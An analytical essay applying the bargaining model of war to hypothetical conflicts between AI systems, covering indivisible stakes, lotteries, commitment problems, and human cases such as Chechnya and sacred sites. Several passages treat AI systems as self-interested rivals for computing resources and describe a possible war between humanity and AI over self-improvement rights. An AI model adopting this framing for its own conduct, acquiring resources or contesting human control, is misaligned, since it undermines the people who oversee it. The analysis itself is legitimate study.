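# Indivisible stakes as a cause of war between AI systems

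## Why would rational enemies fight, and what does it mean for a stake to be indivisible?

The bargaining model of war treats war as one possible outcome of a negotiation. Two parties that want the same thing can agree on how to share it, or they can fight and let the winner keep it, and each compares what it would get either way. Political scientists built the model to study governments, but it applies to any parties that have conflicting goals, have some idea of what a fight would bring, and choose whichever option serves them better. Two powerful AI systems could fit that description.

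A stake is indivisible when the parties can settle their dispute over it in only a few ways and can't divide it in whatever proportion they choose. The usual example is a throne, which only one person can occupy at a time. Indivisibility is one of a few explanations for why parties who understand their own interests might still go to war. It is an appealing explanation for conflicts involving AI because it is easy to imagine an AI with a goal that half of the available resources would not help it achieve.

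### The puzzle of costly war

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James D. Fearon (1995) asked why wars happen despite their great costs. He set aside two explanations: that leaders are sometimes irrational, and that the leaders who order a war collect its benefits while soldiers and citizens bear its costs. Both may be true of many wars. Fearon wanted to know why war would still happen when neither applies and each side acts like a single agent that weighs costs and risks correctly.

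A common answer at the time was that a rational agent fights when it expects to gain more from war than it would lose. Fearon objects that this doesn't explain why the parties failed to make a deal. When a war ends, they have some division of whatever they fought over, along with the losses from fighting. They could have agreed on the same division beforehand and avoided those losses, and both of them know this before the war starts. So an explanation of war has to show what kept them from finding a deal, not just that one of them stood to gain by force.

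He made the same complaint about anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could punish an attack. Anarchy explains why nobody steps in to stop a war, but it doesn't by itself explain why two parties would fight when they could settle the dispute with smaller losses.

### Utility and attitudes to risk

Comparing a certain settlement with an uncertain war requires a common scale, usually a utility function. This function assigns each outcome a number such that the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher average value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) defines that average, the gamble's expected utility, as the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

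The numbers come from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas and bananas to citrus fruit, and we assign apples a utility of 1 and citrus fruit a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a banana for certain and a gamble with a 75% chance of an apple and a 25% chance of citrus fruit, then a banana has utility 0.75. Stefánsson, who gives this example in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, stresses that on this approach the utility function describes the agent's preferences in numbers, without implying that the agent has those numbers in its head. We can therefore speak of an AI system's utility function without finding one written down inside the system. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the choice of zero point and unit in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

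Attitudes to risk concern amounts of some good, such as money, land or computing hardware. Given a choice between half of a stock for certain and a fifty-fifty chance of all or nothing, a risk-averse agent takes the half, a risk-neutral agent is indifferent, and a risk-seeking agent takes the chance. Each further unit of the good adds less utility than the last for a risk-averse agent, the same for a risk-neutral one, and more for a risk-seeking one. An agent can be risk-averse about money and risk-seeking about land, so these labels mean little unless the good is specified.

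### The bargaining range

In a simple example, two AI systems, A and B, dispute a stock of resources of size 1, such as computing hardware and the electricity to run it. A would win a war with probability 0.6. Fighting destroys 10% of the stock, and the winner takes the rest. Both systems are risk-neutral, so the utility of a share equals its size.

War is then a costly lottery. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, writes its value to a side as p(1 − d), where p is that side's chance of winning the prize and d is the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys. If A's chance of winning is 0.6, B's is 0.4, and d is 0.1, war is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 to A and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 to B. The two values add up to 0.90 because fighting destroys the other 0.10.

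Now let x be A's share in a peaceful settlement, which leaves B with 1 − x. A prefers the settlement to war if x is more than 0.54. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 0.36, or equivalently if x is less than 0.64. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives A between 0.54 and 0.64 to war, and these splits make up the bargaining range. In Fearon's notation, the range runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>, where p is A's chance of winning and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are each side's cost of fighting, here 0.06 and 0.04. If both sides are risk-neutral, the width of the range equals the total cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

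In Fearon's example, two people can divide $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance at the whole sum. The fight is worth $30 to each, so any split that gives each of them at least $31 leaves both better off than fighting.

The split within that range can depend on who makes the offer. In the version taught in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Applications*, A makes one demand and B can only accept it or fight. A therefore demands the most B will accept, which is 0.64 in the example. If B makes the only offer instead, A gets 0.54 and B keeps 0.46. The difference is a tenth of the stock. Both systems have reason to haggle over it, but not to let the haggling turn into a war, which would destroy an equal amount.

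It also doesn't matter who holds the stock at the start. Suppose A has only 0.3 of it today. A can expect 0.54 from war, so it has a motive to attack, and the older account would have treated that motive as enough to explain the war. But B does better by handing over another 0.24 and keeping 0.46 than by fighting for an expected 0.36. Powell shows that, in the simple model, the satisfied side always prefers to concede enough to satisfy the other, however much that is, as long as fighting destroys something of value and both sides know the facts.

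Aversion to risk makes peace easier still. Suppose the utility of a share is its square root, so that each further unit adds less than the one before. War is then only as good as a guaranteed share of 0.324 for A and 0.144 for B, and the bargaining range runs from 0.324 to 0.856. Even if war destroyed nothing, the range would run from 0.36 to 0.84, because both sides would give up part of the stake to avoid the gamble.

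### What has to be true for the range to exist

Fearon lists three assumptions behind this result. The first is that the sides know there is some true probability that A would win. If the two systems hold conflicting estimates of it, they may not see any division that both prefer to war. If each puts its own chance of victory at 0.6, for example, each would value war at 0.54, and a stock of size 1 cannot give both 0.54. Fearon argues that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so the disagreement needs explaining.

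He also assumes that neither side likes to gamble over the thing in dispute. A leader who did, he writes, would resemble a compulsive gambler, accepting one bet after another until the state is gone. He doubts that many leaders have been like this, though Hitler may be an exception. His judgement is about people who come to run states and normally want to keep them, so it gives little guidance about AI systems, whose goals may not resemble a leader's.

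The remaining assumption is that the parties can divide the prize anywhere, so that x can take any value between 0 and 1. Without it, peace depends on which divisions are possible. If the stock must go whole to one side, the only settlements are x = 1 and x = 0. Either way, the side left with nothing prefers to fight, since war would bring A 0.54 and B 0.36. Allowing an even split does not help, because A will not take 0.5 when it can expect 0.54. Dividing the stock into quarters does not help either, because every split gives A at most 0.5 or B at most 0.25. But if the stock comes in five equal lumps, A can have three and B two, which gives each side more than it expects from war.

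How finely the stock must divide therefore depends on the cost of war. If the lumps are smaller than 0.10, some division will always fall within a range 0.10 wide, but with larger lumps there may be none. If fighting destroyed more than a sixth of the stock, A would value war at less than 0.5, and both sides would prefer an even split to fighting. Fearon therefore gives small costs and bad luck as the conditions under which a lumpy prize could lead rational parties to war.

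### Three ways for bargaining to fail

Each of Fearon's explanations gives a reason why rational parties might not settle inside the range. The first is private information and a motive to misrepresent it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it struck at once. Japan had far better intelligence and knew more about the quality of its own army. It could not simply announce this, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe a boast that any rival might make, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have spoiled the plan.

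A commitment problem arises when a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Suppose everyone expects A's chance of victory to rise from 0.6 to 0.9 next year. A can offer B 0.4 of the stock today, but next year war will be worth only 0.09 to B, and A will be able to demand up to 0.91 for itself. If nothing can hold A to its promise, B may do better to fight now, while fighting is still worth 0.36. Fearon explains preventive wars this way. In his account, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not fear an attack.

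Fearon's third explanation is indivisibility, which he discusses far less than the other two. He accepts the logic. If an issue can be resolved in only a finite number of ways, it may be that none of them falls within the range both sides prefer to war. But in the article's abstract he names essentially two mechanisms that can explain why rational states fight, and indivisibility is not one of them.

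### Why Fearon found indivisibility unconvincing

One reason for his doubt is that states rarely quarrel over an issue with only one dimension. A dispute over a province also involves trade, borders, minorities, debts and where troops are stationed, and a side that gives way on one point can ask for something on another.

The parties can also use side payments, in which the one that concedes the disputed thing receives something else of value. If A takes the whole of an indivisible stock and gives B other goods worth between 0.36 and 0.46 on the same scale, both do better than they would by fighting. History supports Fearon on this point. Before the age of nationalism, princes regularly bought, sold and partitioned land. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and as late as 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. In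 principle, money can make any prize divisible, because the parties can adjust the payment as finely as they like even when they cannot adjust the prize.

Even if an issue has only two resolutions, the parties can take turns or draw lots. A could hold the stock for six years in every ten, or the two could agree to a draw that A wins with probability 0.6. Fearon's example of drawing lots comes from Diego Gambetta's book on the Sicilian Mafia, whose dons have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among the families. Fearon gives the idea only a few lines, but Powell later built on it to argue that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war.

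Fearon concedes that such arrangements often seem unavailable in practice. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870, for example, arose from a dispute over which prince would become king of Spain. In theory, two princes could have alternated, with longer turns for the one whose backer was stronger. Fearon supposes that nobody thought of this. Alternating kings would have violated so many conventions and norms that the arrangement could not have worked domestically. On this reading, expectations about kingship made the throne indivisible.

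Fearon takes the same view of territory. Rulers at the Congress of Vienna could divide and trade land more freely than the negotiators after the First World War could. Nationalism had made it harder for leaders to give up land without trouble at home, though the land itself was as divisible as before. Many issues that lead to war may therefore be effectively indivisible, but Fearon traces this to domestic politics and similar mechanisms, so he thinks an explanation of the war should start there.

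Some territory looks indivisible only because the side asked to give up part of it fears further demands. Before the Winter War of 1939, the Soviet Union demanded a few tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, and the Finns refused, largely because they did not trust Stalin to stop there. When land carries military advantage, as the Golan Heights do, a small concession can shift the odds in the next dispute, and the side that concedes cannot trust the other to leave that advantage unused. Fearon classes this as a commitment problem. He adds that it can lead to war only under narrow conditions, since even the smallest transferable piece of land must produce a sudden, large jump in one side's chances of victory.

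Teachers have largely followed Fearon. Game Theory 101's *Issue Indivisibility*, a page for students, treats indivisibility as an explanation of war in theory but not in practice, because states can make side payments. But much of this argument is specific to states, which have many issues to link and much to trade. When they fail to trade, their own publics are usually the reason. An AI system acting for itself has no voters to offend by selling a province, which removes the main source of indivisibility that Fearon found. Whether it would accept payment depends on what its goal makes valuable, whereas in Fearon's cases someone on each side nearly always wanted money.

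### Things that cannot be cut and shares that have no value

People use the word "indivisible" for two different situations. In one, the stake itself is hard to divide. *Dividing the Indivisible*, a working paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, points out that almost everything can be divided somehow, so it usually takes the word to mean that division is difficult or costly. In the running example, this would be the case if A and B could split the stock only by breaking up a computing cluster, and the parts did less work than the whole. If the split wastes 5% of the value, 0.95 remains, which is enough to give A more than 0.54 and B more than 0.36. If it wastes 15%, only 0.85 remains, and no split can satisfy both, because dividing the stock would destroy more value than fighting over it. Even then, A and B still prefer more to less, and a payment in some other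 good can make up the difference.

In the other situation, the stock can be divided, and the problem is one agent's goal. Suppose A's goal requires 0.8 of the stock, so that any smaller share is worth nothing to it and any larger share is worth as much as the whole. B is risk-neutral, as before. Victory would leave A with 0.9, which is enough, so war is worth 0.6 to A. B will accept no less than 0.36, so A can get at most 0.64 by agreement, which is worth nothing to it. The bargaining range is therefore empty, even though the parties could divide the hardware chip by chip.

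The two situations break different assumptions of the model. A stake that nobody can divide breaks the assumption of a continuous range of settlements. An agent with no use for part of a stake breaks the assumption that neither side is risk-seeking over resources, because it would prefer an even chance of everything to a certain half. Fearon offers two possible examples of indivisible issues, which he calls not wholly convincing, and each arguably fits a different situation. Only one prince can wear the crown at a time, though either might have valued wearing it for a few years. An abortion law can set its limit at any number of weeks, so if the issue resists compromise, it is because some of those who care about it see little value in a middle position.

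An indivisible good and an all-or-nothing goal can look the same from outside, because in both cases the parties refuse every proposed split. Offering some other good would help to tell them apart. A party that wants an indivisible good will give it up for enough of something else, while a party whose goal gives no value to partial success will refuse any offer that neither takes it past its threshold for success nor serves another of its goals.

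## If the parties can draw lots, is indivisibility a cause of war at all?

A party that refuses every share of a prize may still accept a chance of getting all of it. It takes such a chance whenever it goes to war over an indivisible prize, because one side ends up with the whole prize and the other with nothing. Fearon mentioned drawing lots as a way around indivisible stakes, but he still called indivisibility a logically tenable explanation of war. Powell goes further and argues that if both sides lose something by fighting, there is always a lottery they would both prefer to war, so something else must explain why they fight.

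### A draw with the same odds as war

Suppose that A and B's stock of resources must go whole to one of them, and that war is worth 0.54 to A and 0.36 to B, as before. If they agree to draw lots at the odds of war, A gets the stock with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The winner takes it undamaged, so the draw is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. In Powell's notation, where p is A's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the stock that war destroys, the draw is worth p to A and 1 − p to B, while war is worth p(1 − d) and (1 − p)(1 − d). Both sides therefore prefer the draw whenever d is above zero. Powell calls the draw a costless lottery, in contrast to the costly lottery of war.

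The odds of the draw need not match those of war exactly. A prefers the draw to war if A's chance of winning the draw is above 0.54, and B prefers it if A's chance is below 0.64. When the parties could divide the stock, both preferred a division to war if A's share was between the same two numbers. An indivisible stock rules out those shares, but both parties would still accept a draw that gives A any chance in that range.

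Powell's derivation covers any costly way of settling who gets the prize, however many stages it has. A and B might begin with threats, go on to sabotage, and fight openly only if neither gave way. The result depends only on each side's probability of ending up with the prize and the average fraction of the prize destroyed when that side wins. If these are p<sub>A</sub> and d<sub>A</sub> for A and p<sub>B</sub> and d<sub>B</sub> for B, the process is worth p<sub>A</sub>(1 − d<sub>A</sub>) to A and p<sub>B</sub>(1 − d<sub>B</sub>) to B. Drawing lots with chances p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> gives both of them more. Suppose A would end up with the stock 55% of the time and lose 5% of it on the way, while B would end up with it 45% of the time and lose 20%. The process is worth about 0.52 to A and 0.36 to B, while drawing lots at the same odds is worth 0.55 to A and 0.45 to B.

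The argument also works without Fearon's assumption that neither side is risk-seeking. Suppose A and B can divide the stock, but the utility of a share is its square, so that half the stock is worth only a quarter as much as the whole. War is then worth 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.486 to A, which would need a guaranteed share of about 0.70 to match it. B would need about 0.57, so no division can satisfy both. But a draw at the odds of war is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, and both would prefer to war any draw that gave A a chance between 0.486 and 0.676. This range is wider than the one for risk-neutral systems because losing the last tenth of the stock reduces a risk-seeking system's utility more. In a note, Powell credits Fearon with pointing out that the argument extends to risk-seeking parties.

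Powell treats first-strike advantages in the same way. If each side would probably win a war that it started by surprise, there may be no split that keeps both from attacking. Even so, any war they fought would be a costly lottery, and both would do better by drawing lots at that war's odds. But they have no way to stop each other from attacking anyway. He concludes that there are two rationalist explanations of war, information problems and commitment problems, not three.

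### Why the loser would break the agreement

Powell compares drawing lots to binding arbitration. The parties to a contract dispute save the cost of a trial by letting an arbitrator decide, and both gain as long as their chances of winning are about the same as in court. Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* explains the bargaining range with a lawsuit that also illustrates this gain. A customer who tripped in a shop has a 60% chance of winning $40,000 from the owner, and a trial would cost each of them $10,000. On average, the customer would gain $14,000 from a trial and the owner would lose $34,000. If arbitration were free and gave the customer the same 60% chance, the owner would lose an average of $24,000 to the customer, so each would be $10,000 better off than after a trial. But arbitration would help little if the loser could ignore the ruling and go to court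 anyway.

A and B have the same difficulty. If they hold the draw and B loses, B has nothing, and war is still worth 0.36 to it, so B attacks. If A loses, A attacks for an expected 0.54. Since the draw leads to war either way, it is worth the same to each of them as war.

This problem arises with any opponent that A needs to bargain with. A had to offer B a chance of winning only because B would rather fight than get nothing, and B would still rather fight after losing the draw.

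A split of a divisible stock needs no such enforcement. If A has 0.6 and B has 0.4, each holds more than it could expect from war, so neither has a reason to attack unless the balance of power changes. With an indivisible stock, one side always ends up with nothing and has a reason to attack. If A won the draw, it could prevent an attack by giving B something else worth at least 0.36, but if A had such goods, the two could have agreed on a side payment instead of drawing lots. Otherwise they need a way to bind the loser, and AI systems may have ways that governments lack.

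### What the argument assumes

Powell assumes that both sides have the same information, and he notes that they therefore assign the same probabilities to the possible outcomes. A draw can still work if their estimates differ slightly. Suppose war would destroy a tenth of the stock, and A puts its chance of winning at 0.6 while B puts its own at 0.45. A then needs a chance above 0.54 in the draw and B needs one above about 0.41, which is possible because these add up to less than 1. A suitable draw exists only if the two estimates of winning add up to less than about 1.11. Above that, A and B have an information problem, which they would also have if they could divide the stock.

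Fighting must also do damage that the parties care about. Fearon claims that war is always wasteful except for a state that enjoys fighting for its own sake, but a party that is indifferent to the damage is another exception. Suppose again that A needs 0.8 of the stock and would still have that much after a victory. War is then worth as much to A as a draw that gives it a 0.6 chance. The two can still make a deal, because B does care about the damage and would accept a draw that gave A a chance of up to 0.64. If B had the same kind of goal as A, though, neither would lose anything by fighting. The only draw that both would accept would have the same odds as war, and neither would have a reason to prefer it to fighting.

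The remaining assumption is that the parties have a random device neither can rig, and that they care only about who gets the prize and in what condition. An agent that ranks gambles by expected utility has no reason to care how the chances are produced unless the method is part of the outcome it values, which it may well be. A government, for example, might accept losing a holy city in battle but refuse to stake it on a coin toss. For that government, the draw and the war differ in more than the damage, so Powell's comparison no longer shows which one it prefers.

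Goddard (2010), in *Constructing Indivisibility*, objects that rational choice theories assume away indivisibility by reducing it to mechanisms within the bargaining process. She wants to know how a territory becomes indivisible. Powell, who discusses her earlier work, grants that it is worth asking whether states bargain harder over some issues than others, but he denies that the answer would explain war. The two are mostly answering different questions, but her objection weakens his argument if whatever makes a territory indivisible also makes drawing lots for it unacceptable, because his argument assumes that the parties could accept a lottery.

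### How writers on AI classify indivisibility

Some writers who apply the bargaining model to AI follow Powell, some keep indivisibility as a separate cause, and some do both. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, consider a lottery over a holy site and treat it as a commitment problem, but the taxonomy in their appendix has a separate entry for "indivisibility and inability to randomize". These positions are compatible, because parties that can hold a draw but can't bind the loser lack commitment, while indivisibility is still part of the explanation when they can't hold a draw at all and being able to keep promises wouldn't help them. Powell's argument depends on the parties being able to hold a draw, a condition that is easy to miss and that the appendix entry makes explicit.

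In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the model to a conflict between humanity and AI systems with roughly human-level power. He concentrates on three causes of war: disagreement about who would win, shifts in power, and missing focal points. Focal points are obvious limits, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons, that each side can expect the other to respect. He also briefly discusses rushed decisions, hostility like that between ethnic groups, and leaders who use AI systems as scapegoats, but he does not name indivisibility.

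Goldstein is right to treat a dispute over AI systems' claim to a right to improve themselves as a power shift, although it looks like a dispute over an indivisible stake. He writes that no obvious compromise is possible, because a limited right to self-improvement would produce a limited shift in power. In principle, the parties could set the limit at many different levels, so the stake is not indivisible in the way a throne is. But any concession by humans would make the AI systems stronger the next time the two sides bargained, as with the Golan Heights.

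Goldstein uses "commitment problem" more loosely elsewhere. He applies the term to missing focal points, which he models as a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. Both do best if both choose limited war, so neither would gain by breaking an agreement to do so, but neither is sure what the other will do. Powell distinguishes such coordination failures from commitment problems. He mentions them in a note as another approach that Fearon had suggested, and considers them a weak explanation without a theory of why the parties would end up with the worse result.

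Hendrycks classifies indivisibility as a commitment problem, along with power shifts and first-strike advantages. Powell classifies it the same way, but Hendrycks's explanation is closer to Fearon's. He writes that parties cannot reach a reasonable settlement over an indivisible good through bargaining, though side payments sometimes help, and his passage on indivisibility does not mention lotteries. He also overstates how large side payments must be when he says they must be worth more than the good itself, since B would give up its claim to the stock for anything worth more than 0.36.

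His AI example is a training system so powerful that whoever has access to it will eventually be able to dominate the world. Dividing its computing power among the parties would erase its advantage over the systems they already have, so Hendrycks thinks it may be rational for them to fight over it. Indivisibility alone doesn't make fighting rational, though, because the parties would do better to draw lots if they agree on each side's odds of winning and fighting would damage anything they care about. But the winner of the draw would go on to dominate the loser, so the loser would have a strong reason to attack before the winner could use the system. This is a severe commitment problem, but Hendrycks doesn't explain the example this way.

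Even the textbook's supporting material uses a different classification. *Conflict*, a page of review questions on its website, lists indivisibility as a separate factor, next to power shifts and information problems. Its answer is that no negotiated settlement is possible when two parties cannot split the value they are competing over, the claim Powell set out to refute. Lecture slides from 2023 on MIT OpenCourseWare also depart from Powell's classification, still presenting indivisible goods as one of three rationalist causes of war, alongside shifting power and uncertainty about war's costs.

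### Whether the label matters

Whether we call the cause indivisibility or an inability to commit makes no difference to what A and B do. They fight if nothing can hold the loser to the result of a draw and neither side has anything else to offer. If something can hold the loser to the result, they draw lots. War between them requires both an indivisible stock and an inability to commit, since they could split a divisible stock without any enforcement. Powell names the inability to commit as the cause because it prevents a deal that both parties would prefer. But states under anarchy always have trouble committing themselves, so an explanation of why they fight over one prize and share another must still mention that only the shared prize was divisible.

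Powell's own standard also counts against treating indivisibility as a commitment problem. He warns that the term would be a catch-all if the inability to commit led to war in a different way in each case. He then shows that preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and disputes over strategic territory share a mechanism, in which power shifts by more from one period to the next than the parties would save by avoiding war. That mechanism doesn't explain why the loser of a draw would fight. B's chance of winning a war is 0.4 both before and after the draw, and the only change is that B now knows it will get nothing.

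Fearon and Powell still disagree on substance. Fearon thought that an indivisible stake could leave rational parties with no peaceful settlement that both preferred to war, and Powell shows that this is wrong when his assumptions hold. A and B therefore don't have to divide the stock or find something to trade for it. They can settle the dispute if they can enforce the result of a draw. But better enforcement wouldn't help two systems that lose nothing by fighting or that refuse to stake the prize on a draw, because they would have no agreement to enforce.

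## Do human wars show that some stakes cannot be shared?

Fearon doubted that indivisible stakes had caused many wars, because states usually have something else to trade. Powell describes a growing literature that gives indivisibility a larger role. Most of it concerns land, which two groups can divide by drawing a border. If they won't, the reason must be what the land means to them or what would follow from giving up part of it. AI systems might share some of these reasons but not others.

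### Homelands and precedents

Toft (2001), in *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War*, considers disputes between a government and an ethnic minority over the region where the minority lives. She expects war when the minority demands full independence and the government regards the region as indivisible. If either condition is missing, she thinks they can make a deal. A minority is most likely to demand independence if it is the majority in its region, especially if it considers the region its homeland, because it then has the numbers to fight and a claim that outsiders may recognise. A government is most likely to refuse if it fears that other regions would follow. On this account, Czechoslovakia could split peacefully because no other group was waiting to leave after the Slovaks.

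Toft tested the theory with Minorities at Risk, a dataset that scores rebellion by 275 politically active groups from 0 (none reported) to 7 (protracted civil war). Using each group's highest score between 1985 and 1998, she found an average of 2.78 for groups that formed a majority in their region, 1.17 for groups that lived mainly in one region but were a minority there, 0.66 for scattered groups and 0.33 for mostly urban ones.

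These figures support her account of which groups rebel, but they are weak evidence about indivisibility. A group that dominates its region is better placed to fight, regardless of what it thinks about sharing the land, and the analysis has no variable for whether either side would have accepted a share. Her measure of precedent, whether the state contained three or more regionally concentrated groups, had no statistically significant relationship with rebellion. But 91% of the groups lived in such states, so there were few others to compare them with.

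Her case studies show how the two sides reasoned. After the Soviet Union collapsed, both Tatarstan and Chechnya sought more independence from Moscow. Tatars made up 48.5% of Tatarstan's population, and most Tatars lived elsewhere in Russia. Their leaders bargained mainly over taxes and oil revenue, and signed a treaty with Moscow in February 1994. In Chechnya, about 715,000 of just over a million people were Chechen, and their leader, Dzhokhar Dudayev, insisted on an independent state. Russia sent in troops in December 1994. Days before the war began in earnest, President Yeltsin asked parliament whether it would let Chechnya secede, given that other republics might follow.

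Since Moscow feared a precedent in both cases, Toft attributes the different outcomes to where Tatars and Chechens lived. But the two peoples also had different histories. The Soviet government deported most Chechens in 1944, and more than a quarter of them died. With only two cases, it is hard to tell how much of the Chechen demand came from settlement patterns and how much from the memory of the deportation.

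The first Chechen war ended in 1996 with an agreement to leave the republic's status open until 2001. Even here the parties found an arrangement between independence and Russian rule, but it did not last, and a second war began in 1999.

Long time horizons can make such disputes harder to settle. Dudayev said that 300 years of conflict with Moscow had taught Chechens to survive as a nation and not as individuals. Suppose the losses from a war equal the value of using some land for one year. Those losses are a tenth of the land's value to a party that looks ten years ahead, but a thousandth to one that gives equal weight to each of the next thousand years. The bargaining range between risk-neutral parties is only as wide as their total losses from war, so patient parties may have almost no room for a settlement that does not match the balance of power exactly.

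### How land becomes indivisible

Some of the hardest cases are holy sites. The political scientist Ron Hassner summarises several case studies on his web page *holy places*. Negotiators failed to settle the status of the Temple Mount, or Haram al-Sharif, in Jerusalem before the clashes of 2000, and the dispute between Hindus and Muslims at Ayodhya led to the destruction of the mosque there in 1992. He also describes more successful compromises in Jerusalem in 1967 and Mecca in 1979. In his view, sacred sites are prone to conflict because religious and political actors both want them and nobody can divide them. But the compromises suggest that people can sometimes manage a dispute over a site without dividing it.

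*The Path to Intractability* (Hassner, 2006) argues that territorial disputes also become harder to resolve the longer they last. People come to see the territory as a single whole, its boundaries become clearer, and substitutes for it become harder to find. The last change matters most for side payments. If Hassner is right, a payment that would have settled a dispute in its first year may not settle it after fifty years.

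The anthropologist Richard Sosis, in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, is more hopeful about dividing land than about dividing shrines and holy objects. Unlike a walled shrine, a holy land is often an abstract idea that matches no particular map, so believers can keep the idea whole while their government gives up some of the ground. Israeli governments had declared since 1972 that Gaza was eternally united with Israel, but they transferred its administration to the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1993 and removed the Israeli settlements in 2005. Leaving Gaza did not end the conflict, but it shows that a government can abandon a vow never to divide land. Sosis's argument fits Hassner's, because a dispute that makes boundaries clearer would remove the vagueness that makes division possible.

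*Uncommon Ground* (Goddard, 2006) explains how the arguments used in negotiations can make territory indivisible. Leaders choose arguments to gain an advantage, but these appeal to some groups and alienate others. Some arguments build ties between coalitions and let each side recognise the other's claim as legitimate, while others commit leaders to positions that rule out such recognition. For example, a leader who claims a city because God promised it to his people may win the support of the devout, who will then object if he trades a district for money. If he had claimed the city for reasons of security, he could have accepted demilitarisation or foreign guarantees instead. On this view, the two sides can create an indivisible stake without intending to.

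Even when people's own beliefs make a stake indivisible, they may not be able to undo this easily. Toft, whom Sosis quotes on this point, sees no good reason to treat a constructed indivisibility differently from a natural one unless someone can show that constructed beliefs are relatively easy to change.

### When an offer of money makes things worse

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested whether side payments work when people regard the stake as sacred. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All participants opposed the compromises in question. The researchers classed participants as "moral absolutists" if they rejected any trade-off over the issue, however great the benefit to their people.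 These absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around four in five refugees.

Each participant read a hypothetical peace deal. A third of them, chosen at random, saw a deal with only a painful compromise. Another third saw the same deal with a material benefit added, and the rest saw it with a symbolic concession by the other side. The researchers ran two experiments with each group, and the table shows one experiment per group.

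| Group | Compromise | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
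| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

The material benefit reduced anger and support for violence among participants who opposed the compromise but were not absolutists, as the bargaining model would predict. It increased both among absolutists, even when the benefit was a life free from the threat of war, so they were not just objecting to cash.

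Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They cut the odds of intense anger and disgust by about half among students, and the odds of intense support for a violent response by three quarters among settlers. The researchers had designed the concessions to add nothing of practical value. In the settlers' deal, for example, Israel would absorb no refugees whether or not the Palestinians renounced the right of return. The concessions also did not seem to make participants more confident that the deal would be carried out.

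These were reactions to imaginary deals, and people who say in a survey that no benefit would be enough might decide differently if the offer were real. Atran (Library of Social Science, 2018) reports that material offers can also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. The absolutists in *Sacred bounds* resented offers of money or safety, but their opposition softened when the other side gave up something sacred too. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, told an interviewer in 2006 that if Israel apologised for 1948, the two sides could talk about negotiating over the right of return. Side payments may therefore still work in some of these disputes, but only if they take a form that the other side respects.

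### More wars and more agreements

If people could not share land they valued for its history or holiness, disputes over it should lead to more wars and fewer agreements than other disputes. Hensel and Mitchell (2005), in *Issue indivisibility and territorial claims*, tested this on 191 territorial claims in the Americas and Western Europe between 1816 and 2001. Claims to land with high intangible value, such as homelands and sacred sites, were significantly more likely to lead to militarised disputes and wars, but they were also much more likely to lead to peaceful agreements. One plausible explanation is that governments put more effort, both military and diplomatic, into land they care about. The agreements suggest that states can negotiate over such land, though some agreements may have given all of it to one side.

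*Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, a survey of Israelis and Palestinians, supports the same conclusion. The researchers considered 256 possible peace deals and found that representative samples of both publics valued 55 of them above the status quo, which is a different test from valuing them above war. The common ground included unrestricted access to holy sites and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people, although similar recognition was one of the compromises that had angered absolutists in the earlier experiments. Both results can be right, because a deal may appeal to a public as a whole even if a determined minority would use violence to stop it.

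Powell replies that hard bargaining over such issues doesn't explain war, since both sides would do better to draw lots than to fight. On his account, Moscow and Dudayev fought because neither could rely on the other to accept losing the draw. The studies described here don't refute him, because none of them offered anyone a lottery. But the sacred-value experiments give some reason to doubt that the parties would accept one. People who became angrier when offered a billion dollars a year might react just as badly to a coin toss.

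### What might carry over to AI systems

Many of these causes depend on facts about people. Ethnic groups want their homelands partly to protect their languages and religions, and leaders who won followers by claiming sacred rights fear those followers. An AI system acting for itself might have neither a homeland nor followers. But a system negotiating for a government would have to work within that government's limits, including any refusal to trade sacred land.

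Concern about precedent can also cause war over things other than land. Suppose A holds two stocks of size 1. B demands a share of the first, and a third system, C, will demand a share of the second if A gives B anything. War would be worth 0.54 to A and 0.36 to its opponent in either dispute. If A gives each rival 0.36 to avoid war, it keeps 1.28. But if fighting B would deter C whoever won, A can expect 0.54 from the war and keep all of the second stock, for a total of 1.54. A therefore prefers war to any share B would accept, even though both stocks are perfectly divisible. Drawing lots with B wouldn't help if C then demanded the same. A secret deal with B would help, as would a way for A to prove to C that it would never concede again. The war results from a problem of information or commitment, which can arise without any attachment to land.

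Long time horizons could be a factor in wars between AI systems as well as in human wars, since a system that expected to run indefinitely might consider its losses in a war small compared with the resources it would control afterwards.

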